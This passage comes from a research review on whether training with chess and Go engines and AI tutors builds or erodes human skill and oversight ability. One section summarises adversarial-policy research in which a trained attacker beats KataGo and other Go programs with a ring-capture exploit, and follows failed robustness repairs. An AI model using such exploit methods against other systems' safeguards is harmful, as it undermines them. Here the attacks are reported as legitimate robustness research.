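When neural networks arrived, older engines were already rated about 200 points above the best players. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that neural networks added less than 30 points, and someone who loses to an engine every time may not learn much more from a slightly stronger one. Time limits were also getting shorter, and during the pandemic many players competed from home, which other research has linked to weaker play. Either change could have worsened play enough to hide a small benefit from the new engines.

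Accuracy may also miss some improvement. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and began to give up pieces more often in return for long-term advantages. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, a record for top-level tournaments. Yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019, judged against Stockfish's choices, was below its 2012–2013 peak, though still among his best. A single case can't establish that AlphaZero was the reason for his results, but it does show that a player's results can improve when accuracy does not.

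### Amateurs who chose whether to look

Neither study observes anyone using an engine. *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) comes much closer. On Lichess, any player can have Stockfish analyse a finished game for free. It shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. The player gets no help during the game, so any benefit has to appear in later games.

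Lichess shows whether someone requested an analysis of a game, but not who requested it. Riedl and Bogert therefore use games between people and bots, where the request almost certainly came from the human player. Their data include about 403,000 games by 52,000 people, with at most 50 games per person. Players requested an analysis for roughly 15% of these games.

Before any correction for motivation, the study's model estimates a 21% chance that players ask for an analysis after a game they didn't lose and an 11% chance after a loss. The total number of analysed games was unrelated to how well they played later, but each analysed loss was associated with a 0.06-point increase in later accuracy and each analysed win with a 0.04-point decrease.

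The 2024 version interpreted these patterns as effects of the feedback. On that reading, people sought praise when they should have studied their defeats, and choosing the right games to analyse was itself a skill.

The effects were small even if one accepts this. Accuracy averaged 88, and ten analysed losses would add 0.6 points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation between games (6.5). The estimated gain per analysed loss also shrinks as more games are included, from 0.11 points for each player's first 30 games to 0.06 for the first 50 and 0.03 for the first 70.

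### How the gain disappears

The current version of the paper reaches a different conclusion because Riedl and Bogert now correct for players' reasons for asking. Their original model already compared each player's games with one another. This controlled for anything constant about a player, such as talent, but not for motivation, which changes from week to week.

A player might be keen on chess in March and distracted in April. She goes over most of her losses with an engine in March and averages 89 for accuracy, then stops in April and averages 87. Even if the analysis taught her nothing, the engine would seem to have added two points, because she played better in the month she used it. Analysed losses are especially likely to produce this illusion, since reviewing a defeat probably takes more motivation than reviewing a win.

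Riedl and Bogert deal with this in two steps, with a method called a control function. They first predict whether a player will request an analysis, using circumstances that should affect the request but not the quality of play, such as whether the player already knew about the feature and how much other people were using it that day. The part of the decision that this prediction doesn't explain should include the player's motivation at the time. They then add this unexplained part to the model of later performance, so that the estimated effect of the engine no longer includes the effect of motivation.

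After this correction, the apparent gain from feedback falls to zero. The paper now attributes all of it to motivation, and says that motivated people improve with or without the AI. A similar correction for the reasons people lose reverses the claim that players avoid looking at their losses, and players turn out to be more likely to ask for an analysis after a loss. Tired or bored players tend to lose more and also to skip the analysis, which had made it look as if losing put people off.

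How far to believe the corrected result depends on those circumstances. Keen players probably discover the analysis feature sooner, in which case knowing about it is partly a sign of motivation. This matters because the correction relies almost entirely on that variable. Its coefficient in the logistic model is 36.5, which means only that players who didn't know about the feature almost never requested an analysis. Other people's use on the same day barely predicts requests (0.04, with a standard error of 0.02). Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that their method can't directly test whether such variables are valid. Corrections of this kind also tend to make estimates less precise, so a small benefit remains possible. A trial in chess clubs avoided the problem by using random assignment.

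The zero result also comes from fairly light use of engines. Players who reached 50 games against bots took an average of 53 days to get there, and the data don't show whether someone studied an analysis for an hour or closed it after ten seconds.

### A wider gap and fewer openings

In Western Europe, chess computers helped weaker players catch up. Riedl and Bogert find the opposite on Lichess, where players in the upper half of the ratings gained 0.037 accuracy points for each analysed game and those in the lower half gained 0.021. However, the weakest players gained more than those in the middle. Stronger players were also more willing to go over their losses.

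These two figures are not corrected for motivation. If analysis has no effect on the average player after that correction, the difference between 0.037 and 0.021 may exist mostly because the strong players who use analysis are especially motivated. The difference is also small, at 0.16 points after ten analysed games. The Western European result is better evidence on this question, because access there didn't depend on motivation. A machine at home may also help weaker players by giving them an opponent when they have nobody to play, which an optional report does not do.

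Riedl and Bogert study the variety of openings with a design that depends less on who chooses to use the engine. Lichess released 42 major updates between late 2020 and mid-2023. Riedl and Bogert count 24 of them as changes to the AI feature because their release notes mention the word "analysis". The other 18 provide a baseline for what happens after an update of any kind. For each update, they compare the variety of openings in the 15 days before and the 15 days after. Most players don't know when an update is coming, so they can't easily change their behaviour in advance.

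After the unrelated updates, variety rose by 0.12 on the study's scale, which could be chance (p = 0.115). After the analysis updates, it fell by 0.16, a difference of 0.28 between the two changes (p = 0.005). A large part of that difference comes from the uncertain rise after the unrelated updates. An update to the analysis page also doesn't necessarily mean that more people used it, and two weeks is a short time to learn new openings.

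The paper reports measuring openings across the entire platform, but it also reports leaving out early days with fewer than 100 games. Lichess hosts about three million games a day, so the measure probably covers only games against bots.

Individual players show a weak tendency in the same direction. Those who had analysed more games were more likely to repeat an opening from their last five games. Riedl and Bogert write that 1% more feedback makes repetition about 4% more likely, but this misreads their model. The coefficient of 0.04 applies to the logarithm of the number of analysed games, so doubling that number raises the odds of repetition by only about 3%.

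Less variety could be a good sign if players are simply giving up bad openings. Riedl and Bogert can't rule this out, but they doubt it is the full explanation, because variety fell mostly among players who had used the analysis. Opponents can also exploit a lack of variety. Riedl and Bogert point out that Carlsen varies his openings to get other players out of the lines they have memorised. His accuracy score from an engine would fall if he chose a slightly inferior move, even if the surprise helped him more than the weaker move hurt him. This may be another reason the accuracy of top players stopped rising.

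### Why Go looks different

The Go studies found a sharp improvement in opening moves soon after superhuman engines became available. The speed at which engines improved explains much of the contrast with chess. Go programs had been far weaker than professionals, but the new ones were rated more than 1,000 points above the best players, according to Bilalić and colleagues, so professionals suddenly had a far stronger opponent to study with. Chess engines took many years to catch up with the top players and then pass them, so even a real benefit would appear as a gradual rise. The top 20 began to improve in the middle or late 1990s, when engines were first getting close to them, which fits this explanation.

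The studies also measure different parts of the game. Most of the Go research measures the opening, where Go professionals improved most. Bilalić and colleagues exclude the first ten moves, where preparation with an engine is most likely to help. Top chess players prepare far beyond move ten, so the study would still capture some of the benefit, but it probably understates the gain in openings.

The type of access to an engine also differed. A Go professional could explore any position in Leela Zero for hours, and an owner of a chess computer could play against it every evening. Riedl and Bogert measure single requests for a report on a finished game, mostly by amateurs. Their estimate of zero effect is good evidence that offering feedback doesn't do much by itself, but it provides little evidence of what a professional gets from daily work with an engine.

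Motivation is a less convincing explanation for the Go results, since there is no obvious reason why all professionals would have become more motivated just as the engines came out. It could still affect comparisons within the profession, such as between younger and older players, because younger players may have worked harder with the new tools.

The chess and Go records suggest that working with a stronger engine can make people better at playing without one, as long as they put in the effort. The gain in chess was modest, and the best players seem to have got most of it before neural networks arrived.

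### Nobody measured whether players catch the engine's errors

All three chess studies grade people by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. If a player correctly rejects a Stockfish recommendation, the player's grade goes down. The blunders in the Cold War study are mistakes by human opponents, and the Lichess data don't record whether anybody disagreed with an analysis.

Centaur chess, in which a person plays with an engine's help, is closer to oversight. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the same players in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments, and concludes that adopting AI makes the abilities that used to win games obsolete. A good centaur player presumably knows when to overrule the engine, but tournament results alone can't show how often players did so or how often they were right.

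Researchers could run a direct test with old engines. Today's Stockfish can find positions in which an engine from 2006 chose a bad move. Researchers could mix these with positions where the old engine chose well, show players each position with the old engine's move, and count both the bad moves they catch and the good moves they wrongly reject. Hardly any serious player today has trained without engines, so the researchers would have to assign engine training themselves and test people before and after it.

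## Convergence on the engine's choices and shared errors

Nearly every serious Go and chess player now studies with one of a few engines. The gains in move quality suggest that this makes each player stronger, but players who learn from the same source may also make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter for oversight because a common way to deal with fallible judges is to use several of them.

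Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

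Learning from one source could still be worth it if each judge improved enough. If all three rose to 90% but made identical mistakes, the panel would score 90%, about the same as the independent panel. But its judges would always agree, even when they were wrong, so disagreement could no longer warn of an error. The independent panel is wrong in 10.4% of cases, but in most of these (9.6% of all cases) one judge votes for the right answer. Someone who reviewed every split vote would look at almost half of all cases, but would have a chance to correct nearly all the errors.

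### Fewer patterns in the corners

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence among Go professionals. The team, which also measured the improvement in opening moves, used about 15 million moves from nearly 70,000 professional games played between 2003 and 2021. They studied joseki, the standard corner sequences, which are supposed to leave both players equally well off. If a sequence favours one side, the other side learns to avoid it and it dies out. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fight.

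The simpler of its two measures of concentration is the combined share of the year's four most common patterns. It stayed between 8% and 13% until the first public superhuman engine came out in February 2017, then rose to as much as 37%.

The other measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squared shares of all patterns, so common patterns count for much more than rare ones. If professionals used 200 patterns equally often, each would have a share of 0.005 and the index would be 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. The actual index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, which is the value for 20 equally common patterns.

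One pattern could account for most of that tenfold rise. Professionals almost never played it before 2017, but it soon reached a share of 18.7%, which adds 0.187² = 0.035 to the index.

The best players converged most. In 2021, ten popular patterns made up 66.8% of those begun by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. The paper reports that the same patterns had shares of 4.02% and 2.48% in 2003, but this comparison exaggerates the change because patterns chosen for their popularity in 2021 were likely to be rarer in earlier years. The two concentration measures don't have this problem, and they also show that the top and bottom groups were similar before 2017 and diverged afterwards.

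Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players can make more use of an engine because it doesn't explain its moves, so a player has to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up. The best players also have no stronger human to learn from. If skilled people in other fields also make more use of AI, the most skilled candidates for a panel of judges will also be the most alike.

The study may overstate how similar the games have become. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed in *go lives*, says the real lesson from engines is that players can break off a standard sequence at almost any point and play elsewhere. Choi and colleagues miss this kind of variety because they leave out sequences in which the players did not take turns in the corner. Even if corner play has narrowed, games can still depart sooner from every earlier game, because familiar corners can combine into new whole-board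 positions.

### Openings since 1600

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, makes the effect of engines look much smaller. This study covers 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, and mainly follows the first two moves. It measures diversity as an effective number of openings:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each opening's share. The effective number equals the actual number of openings if all are equally common, and it falls as a few begin to dominate. Players across the whole database used 256 different openings, but so unevenly that the effective number is only 11.1.

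By this measure, diversity was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. Beheim finds that diversity since the Second World War was highest when players belonged to many small communities, and fell as they merged into a few large ones. The internet probably contributed to this.

People can also converge on a human authority. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of one opening. The move had been becoming more popular and had a respectable winning record, but professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards.

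The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The first two stones usually go in different corners, so they reveal little about how players continue within one corner. Beheim followed games to the seventh move and found that one of the main families of openings had fewer common continuations in the AI period than in the preceding internet period. The internet is also a poor explanation for what Choi and colleagues found, because their measures hardly changed during more than a decade of online play.

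Beheim also measures how much the mix of openings changes from one year to the next. This rate spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its level before AlphaGo, and the third to fifth moves followed a similar course. This does not mean the old variety has come back, because the rate would also fall if players switched to the engine's favourites and stayed with them. The complexity that Cerioli and colleagues measured likewise settled at a new level.

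Choi and colleagues' data on the corners stop in 2021, when concentration was still high. Morse said in 2026 that top players no longer apply most of what they learn from engines when they play other people, but this is one teacher's impression. In chess, the Lichess evidence that engine analysis narrows the range of openings amateurs play covers only the two weeks after each update.

### A ring that KataGo misjudges

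Learning from one source does the most harm where that source is wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched KataGo for such mistakes. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it learned only from its own turns. It didn't need to play Go well in general as long as it beat this one opponent.

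The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves, and about 64 are enough for recent versions of KataGo to play at a superhuman level. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary could win even when KataGo used up to 10 million visits per move. But the adversary is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs.

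The attack wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, and then surrounding the ring from outside. In Go, a group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring and loses all of it. People have no particular trouble with such positions, and an experienced player can easily teach a novice to defend against the attack.

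Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the authors, learned the pattern and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also works on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. A player who checked KataGo's assessment of a ring against one of these programs would probably get the same wrong answer from both.

Professionals had been studying with Leela Zero since late 2017, but it took a program trained to make KataGo lose to turn this weakness into a reliable way of winning. Players may miss such mistakes partly because they have learned to expect a good reason for whatever an engine does. Reporting on Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match against KataGo, the Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, observed that when an engine leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent can be almost certain that it has a reply ready. This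 is usually a sensible assumption, but it would discourage a player from trying to capture the ring. (Shin's two wins did not rely on this weakness, according to Morse.)

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program against the attack in December 2022. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games started from positions in which the attack was under way. The retrained program beat the original adversary.

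Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training new adversaries against each repaired program. For the second repair, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings.

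None of the repairs held up. The table gives results with 65,536 visits per move, far more than the programs usually had in the 2022 test.

| Program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The figure for December 2023 comes from *Adversarial policies in Go* and the others from Tseng and colleagues. Each program faced a different adversary, so the table can't show which repair worked best. The May 2024 version was trained more against the attack than the December one, and its worse result is probably due to a better adversary.

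All four of these adversaries used a form of ring. The variations look similar to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed on the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing because it fails to account for a rule against repeating an earlier position. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did less well when KataGo searched further.

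Pelrine also beat the December 2023 version by hand, but this was a lesser feat than the earlier wins because KataGo was limited to a single visit, which is well below superhuman strength.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues later combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games provided by Wang and colleagues, the original attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91% with the mixed one. But these were existing games, and no adversary had trained against the new network. KataGo's first repair had looked complete until it faced an adversary that had adapted to it.

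According to Morse, the most obvious versions of the attack no longer worked on KataGo by August 2026, although many less obvious weaknesses probably remained. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still lists circular groups among the things Go programs find difficult. The test of the May 2024 version is better evidence than either opinion, but it is more than two years old. It would take a new adversary to find out whether the current KataGo is safe.

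### Better moves or shared mistakes?

Convergence may simply mean that professionals now agree on better moves in the easier positions and have shifted their effort to harder ones. When people learn the right answer to a question they used to guess at, their answers become more alike, and losing that variety does no harm. Choi and colleagues find that the new corner patterns leave the two players more evenly placed than the old ones did. They also find that professionals now spend less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where they can't prepare with an engine.

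Beheim offers another reason to trust the shared choices. Later engines learned Go without human games, yet they arrived at the same main families of openings that people had developed over the twentieth century. Agreement between two sources that learned separately is good evidence that both are right. It is much stronger evidence than agreement among a thousand professionals who have all studied with KataGo, because most of them may only be repeating its choices.

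The finding about balance has the same weakness, since an engine did the grading. Game results could provide a separate check. If a pattern is balanced, each side should win about half of the games that follow it between equal players.

The opposing reading is probably right about most of the convergence, because engines are much stronger than people. But an overseer is needed when the engine is wrong. The studies of convergence count how often players choose the same moves, good or bad, so they don't show whether players' mistakes have become more alike. To find out, researchers would have to take positions where the engine's usual recommendation is known to be wrong and see how many professionals independently choose it.

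The ring shows that people who study with an engine don't inherit all its blind spots. Players can see that the ring is in danger by counting the empty points around it, which they learn to do whether or not they use an engine. A mistake in an opening pattern would be much harder to notice, because its consequences may not appear for a hundred moves and players have little besides the engine's evaluation to judge it by.

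Some players do disagree with KataGo. In commentaries on his own championship games, Shin has pointed out KataGo recommendations that he believes are mistakes, according to Morse. Morse says weaker players, by contrast, have become far too confident that a move is right once KataGo recommends it.

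## Randomised experiments that take the AI away

Go and chess players were not randomly assigned to study with an engine, so we can't be quite certain that the engine made them better. On Lichess, the apparent benefit of engine analysis disappeared when Riedl and Bogert corrected for motivation, and that correction is itself open to doubt. A randomised experiment needs no such correction, because participants are assigned at random to practise with or without AI. Everyone then takes the same test without AI, and the researchers compare the two groups' results.

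The gap only shows how the AI group did relative to the other group. If people who practised with AI score 60 and people who practised alone score 70, the AI group may have lost some skill or may only have improved less. A test before the practice would show which happened, but not every experiment has a good one.

Keeping people away from AI is also hard. In a pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited programmers through a crowdworking platform, and 35% of those in the group without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and began checking screen recordings. This cheating makes the two groups more alike, so it tends to hide part of any effect.

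### The idea that effort drives learning

Several of these experiments start from a theory about when people learn. In 1988 Kurt VanLehn proposed that people learn at impasses, where the method they know can't produce the next step. They have to repair the method, and may keep the repair as new knowledge. Later studies of human tutors found that explanations worked best after the student had got stuck, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). Manu Kapur's work on "productive failure" found that students can understand a concept better if they struggle with a problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. But confusion that drags on turns into frustration or boredom, and then harms learning.

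Teachers therefore face what Koedinger and Aleven (2007) called the assistance dilemma. Learners need enough help that they don't give up, but not so much that they have nothing left to work out. A chatbot that answers everything at once would give too much help, and learners may not notice that they are learning less. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) cites an experiment in which students in demanding classes thought they were learning less than other students but were learning more.

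If the theory is right, AI help should hurt when it replaces the difficult part of a task, and do little damage elsewhere.

### A button that shows the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this on chess players for twelve weeks, which is very long for an experiment of this kind. There were 216 participants, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. All belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger.

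Everyone played practice games on the same app against an engine set to their own level. At important moments, the app told players there was a best move to find but didn't show it. After they moved, the app either confirmed that they had found it or revealed it and explained why it mattered. According to the researchers' project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the only difference between the two groups was that one also had a button that showed the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

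Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the button improved their performance by 64%, and players with it by only 30%. The gap was still there when the researchers tested them again some weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A brief disruption from losing a familiar tool is therefore unlikely to explain it.

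In the first week, players pressed the button about five times per game. By the twelfth week they pressed it 11 times, or once every three to four moves. Using the button gave them better results in the practice games at first, but the other group eventually caught up in those games too, even though they couldn't look up a move before playing it.

The players knew the button had drawbacks. One told the researchers that using it wouldn't help them win games against people later on, and many said it spoiled their sense of achievement. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the button group picked "no tips", making it the most popular option. Stronger players overused the button much as beginners did. The button reduced learning less for players who had been spending the most hours on chess before the experiment, but they still learned less than similar players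 without it.

Part of the gap probably reflects less practice, because players with the button completed 24% fewer games. If improvement were proportional to games played, this alone would reduce 64% to about 49%, and the remaining 19 points would be due to what happened during the games. The researchers attribute the losses to requests for help in positions that were hard for the player but still within reach. Requests in trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. The effort theory predicts this pattern, but players chose when to press the button, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap.

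The experiment had no randomised group without AI. Both groups received the alerts and the feedback, so we can't tell from the 30% whether a player with the button ends up worse than one who trains without AI. Glessmer mentions a comparison with players outside the study, who improved less than either group. But those players hadn't volunteered, and they didn't get the payments of up to $150 or the coaches' reminders that encouraged participants to practise. The comparison suggests that players can learn something even from badly used engine help, but it is no less vulnerable to self-selection than the Lichess data.

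The result also fits older evidence from Western Europe, where players with access to chess computers got slightly better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that those machines replaced the opponent and did not interfere with the player's own training. Someone who practised against a chess computer in 1985 still had to find every move unaided, as did the players in the experiment who had no button.

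### Two chatbots in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school. This experiment did include a group without AI. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers first reviewed a topic the class had already covered, then students practised on problems and took a test. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to one of three kinds of practice and repeated the cycle for four topics, with 90 minutes of practice on each.

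Some classes practised without AI. Others used GPT Base, an ordinary chat window with GPT-4. The rest used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to withhold the answer and offer hints that teachers had designed. The table compares each chatbot group with the classes that practised without AI.

| Practice with | Grades during practice | Grades on the later test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
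| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | roughly the same |

The practice grades alone would have suggested the opposite of GPT Base's actual effect. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used it as a crutch. Unlike the chess players, these students didn't realise they were doing so, and said in surveys that they did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the 17% fall at 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class only to about the 42nd percentile.

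The GPT Tutor result casts some doubt on whether better design can fix the problem. The tutor's hints removed most or all of the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who practised without AI, even though their practice grades more than doubled.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three much shorter experiments with 1,222 paid participants from the website Prolific. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and three more problems followed. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 73%. The AI group also skipped 20%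 of them, compared with 11% for the control group, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

That first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems or failed an attention check. People in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still solve three problems by copying the AI's answers. Liu and colleagues dropped 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI users.

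The second experiment gave people a short test before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 (71% for people who had used AI, 77% for the others), and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be chance (p = 0.24). In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the test questions and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%. The claim that AI makes people give up sooner therefore depends mostly on this third experiment, in which 168 people answered three reading questions each.

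Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI.

| Main use of AI, by people's own account | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group (no AI available) | – | 77% |

Liu and colleagues warn that the differences between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints are not necessarily causal. The people who never used the AI practised alone, exactly as the control group did, yet they solved 12 points more. They were probably more able or keener from the start, although the three easy questions at the beginning had shown no significant difference between the groups, and with only 37 people who never used the AI, chance may have played a part. If the people who ignored the AI were better than average, the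 people who copied from it were probably worse, and the AI did not cause all of their low score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people do worse after ten minutes because instant answers change their sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel like a chore. They also think that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. A commenter on Glessmer's post gives a more mundane explanation. Participants got about three dollars however well they did, so they had reason to finish quickly, and many may not have felt like doing fractions by hand once they lost the tool.

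The control group had also just practised on 11 problems and seen the right solution after each mistake. Some of the gap in correct answers may exist because the AI group missed this chance to improve, rather than because it lost ability.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

For their main study, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions to both. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme the study was part of.

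The programmers' 17 is a difference in percentage points, whereas the 17 from the mathematics lessons is a relative fall in grades. In standard deviations, the programmers' gap is 0.74, about four times the mathematics gap, though the estimate is rough because each group had only 26 people. The assisted group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. Some people spent as long as 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

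Shen and Tamkin designed the quiz around the skills needed to supervise AI-written code, with questions on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). The gap between the groups was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. Both groups had code to read during the tasks, but the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. This pattern fits VanLehn's impasse theory. However, Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare question types, so the result needs repeating.

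Of the results here, this one comes closest to error detection. But someone who is asked about a bug knows there is one to find, while an overseer has to check without knowing whether the code has any.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
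| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started alone with a few questions, then handed over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows average 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three average 33%. These groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so this table has the same weakness as the fractions table. Good programmers may ask better questions. Still, the people who kept handing their errors to the assistant took the longest and learned the least.

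More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, though The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, so experienced people can apparently also fail to learn something new if an AI does it for them. This matters for oversight because anyone who supervises a fast-improving AI will keep meeting methods they haven't seen before.

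Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user. Some participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions several times, which probably taught them something about the task.

### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. The researchers chose at random who could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without AI.

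Students in the control group answered 56.3% of the first test correctly, and those who could use AI did 6.7 percentage points better. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Each gain is about 0.27 standard deviations. Only about two thirds of the students allowed to use AI did so, so the effect on actual users should be larger, roughly 10 points on the first test. The students allowed to use AI also scored higher for style and relevance on their second essays, which they wrote without it, although the gain in overall quality could be due to chance.

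Some of the first gain came from cheating, which was 12.6 percentage points more common among the students who had been allowed to use AI while studying. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain.

Other experiments found gains too. Lira and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing with or without an AI tool. Those who used it put in less effort but improved more on a writing test the next day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that effort drives learning. The researchers suspect that the AI taught by example. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 people, in which scores rose by 17% with hints from ChatGPT and by 1.85% with no help. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke with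 334 students preparing for an economics exam, in which an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone.

Other experiments had null results. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better emails and performance reviews with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues, who compared the AI to an exoskeleton, found the same when consultants without technical training used it for data science.

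### Why the experiments disagree

Most of these results can go on one scale, the difference, measured in standard deviations, between people who practised with AI and people who practised without it. The figure for Lira and colleagues' study is the one that Contractor and Reyes cite.

| Experiment | Task | When the test came | Difference without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library | Straight after | −0.74 |
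| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading | Straight after | −0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | Straight after | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | School mathematics | After practice | −0.19 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Technical topic | A week later | +0.27 |
| Lira and colleagues | Writing | A day later | +0.41 |

Contractor and Reyes combined 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. So the typical experiment finds that people learn more with AI, but the average includes tutors designed to teach. They observe that losses often occur where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains where it acts as a coach.

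Contractor and Reyes's own students had ordinary ChatGPT, which could have written the whole essay. Contractor and Reyes think these students gained because many of them used it to explain things. From the chat logs, they classify 49% of the AI users as working with the AI and 32% as having it do the work. A week later, the first group was 0.29 standard deviations ahead of the control group, which had no AI, and the second group was 0.19 ahead. Neither lead is statistically significant by the usual test, and the difference between them is small. The two groups differed more clearly in their essays, but even there the students who had let ChatGPT write for them did no worse than the control group.

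The way the experiments handled time may explain more. At Middlebury, students had to stay for at least 50 minutes, and correct answers earned them tickets in a prize draw. AI did not shorten their study time, but they spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told their programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. Participants in the fraction experiments also got a flat fee. People who save time with AI under those conditions can leave early. Contractor and Reyes make a similar point about their own result, and warn that students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to spend less time on it.

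Many reviewers at work are in the second position. They have a queue to get through, and nobody pays them to learn from each item.

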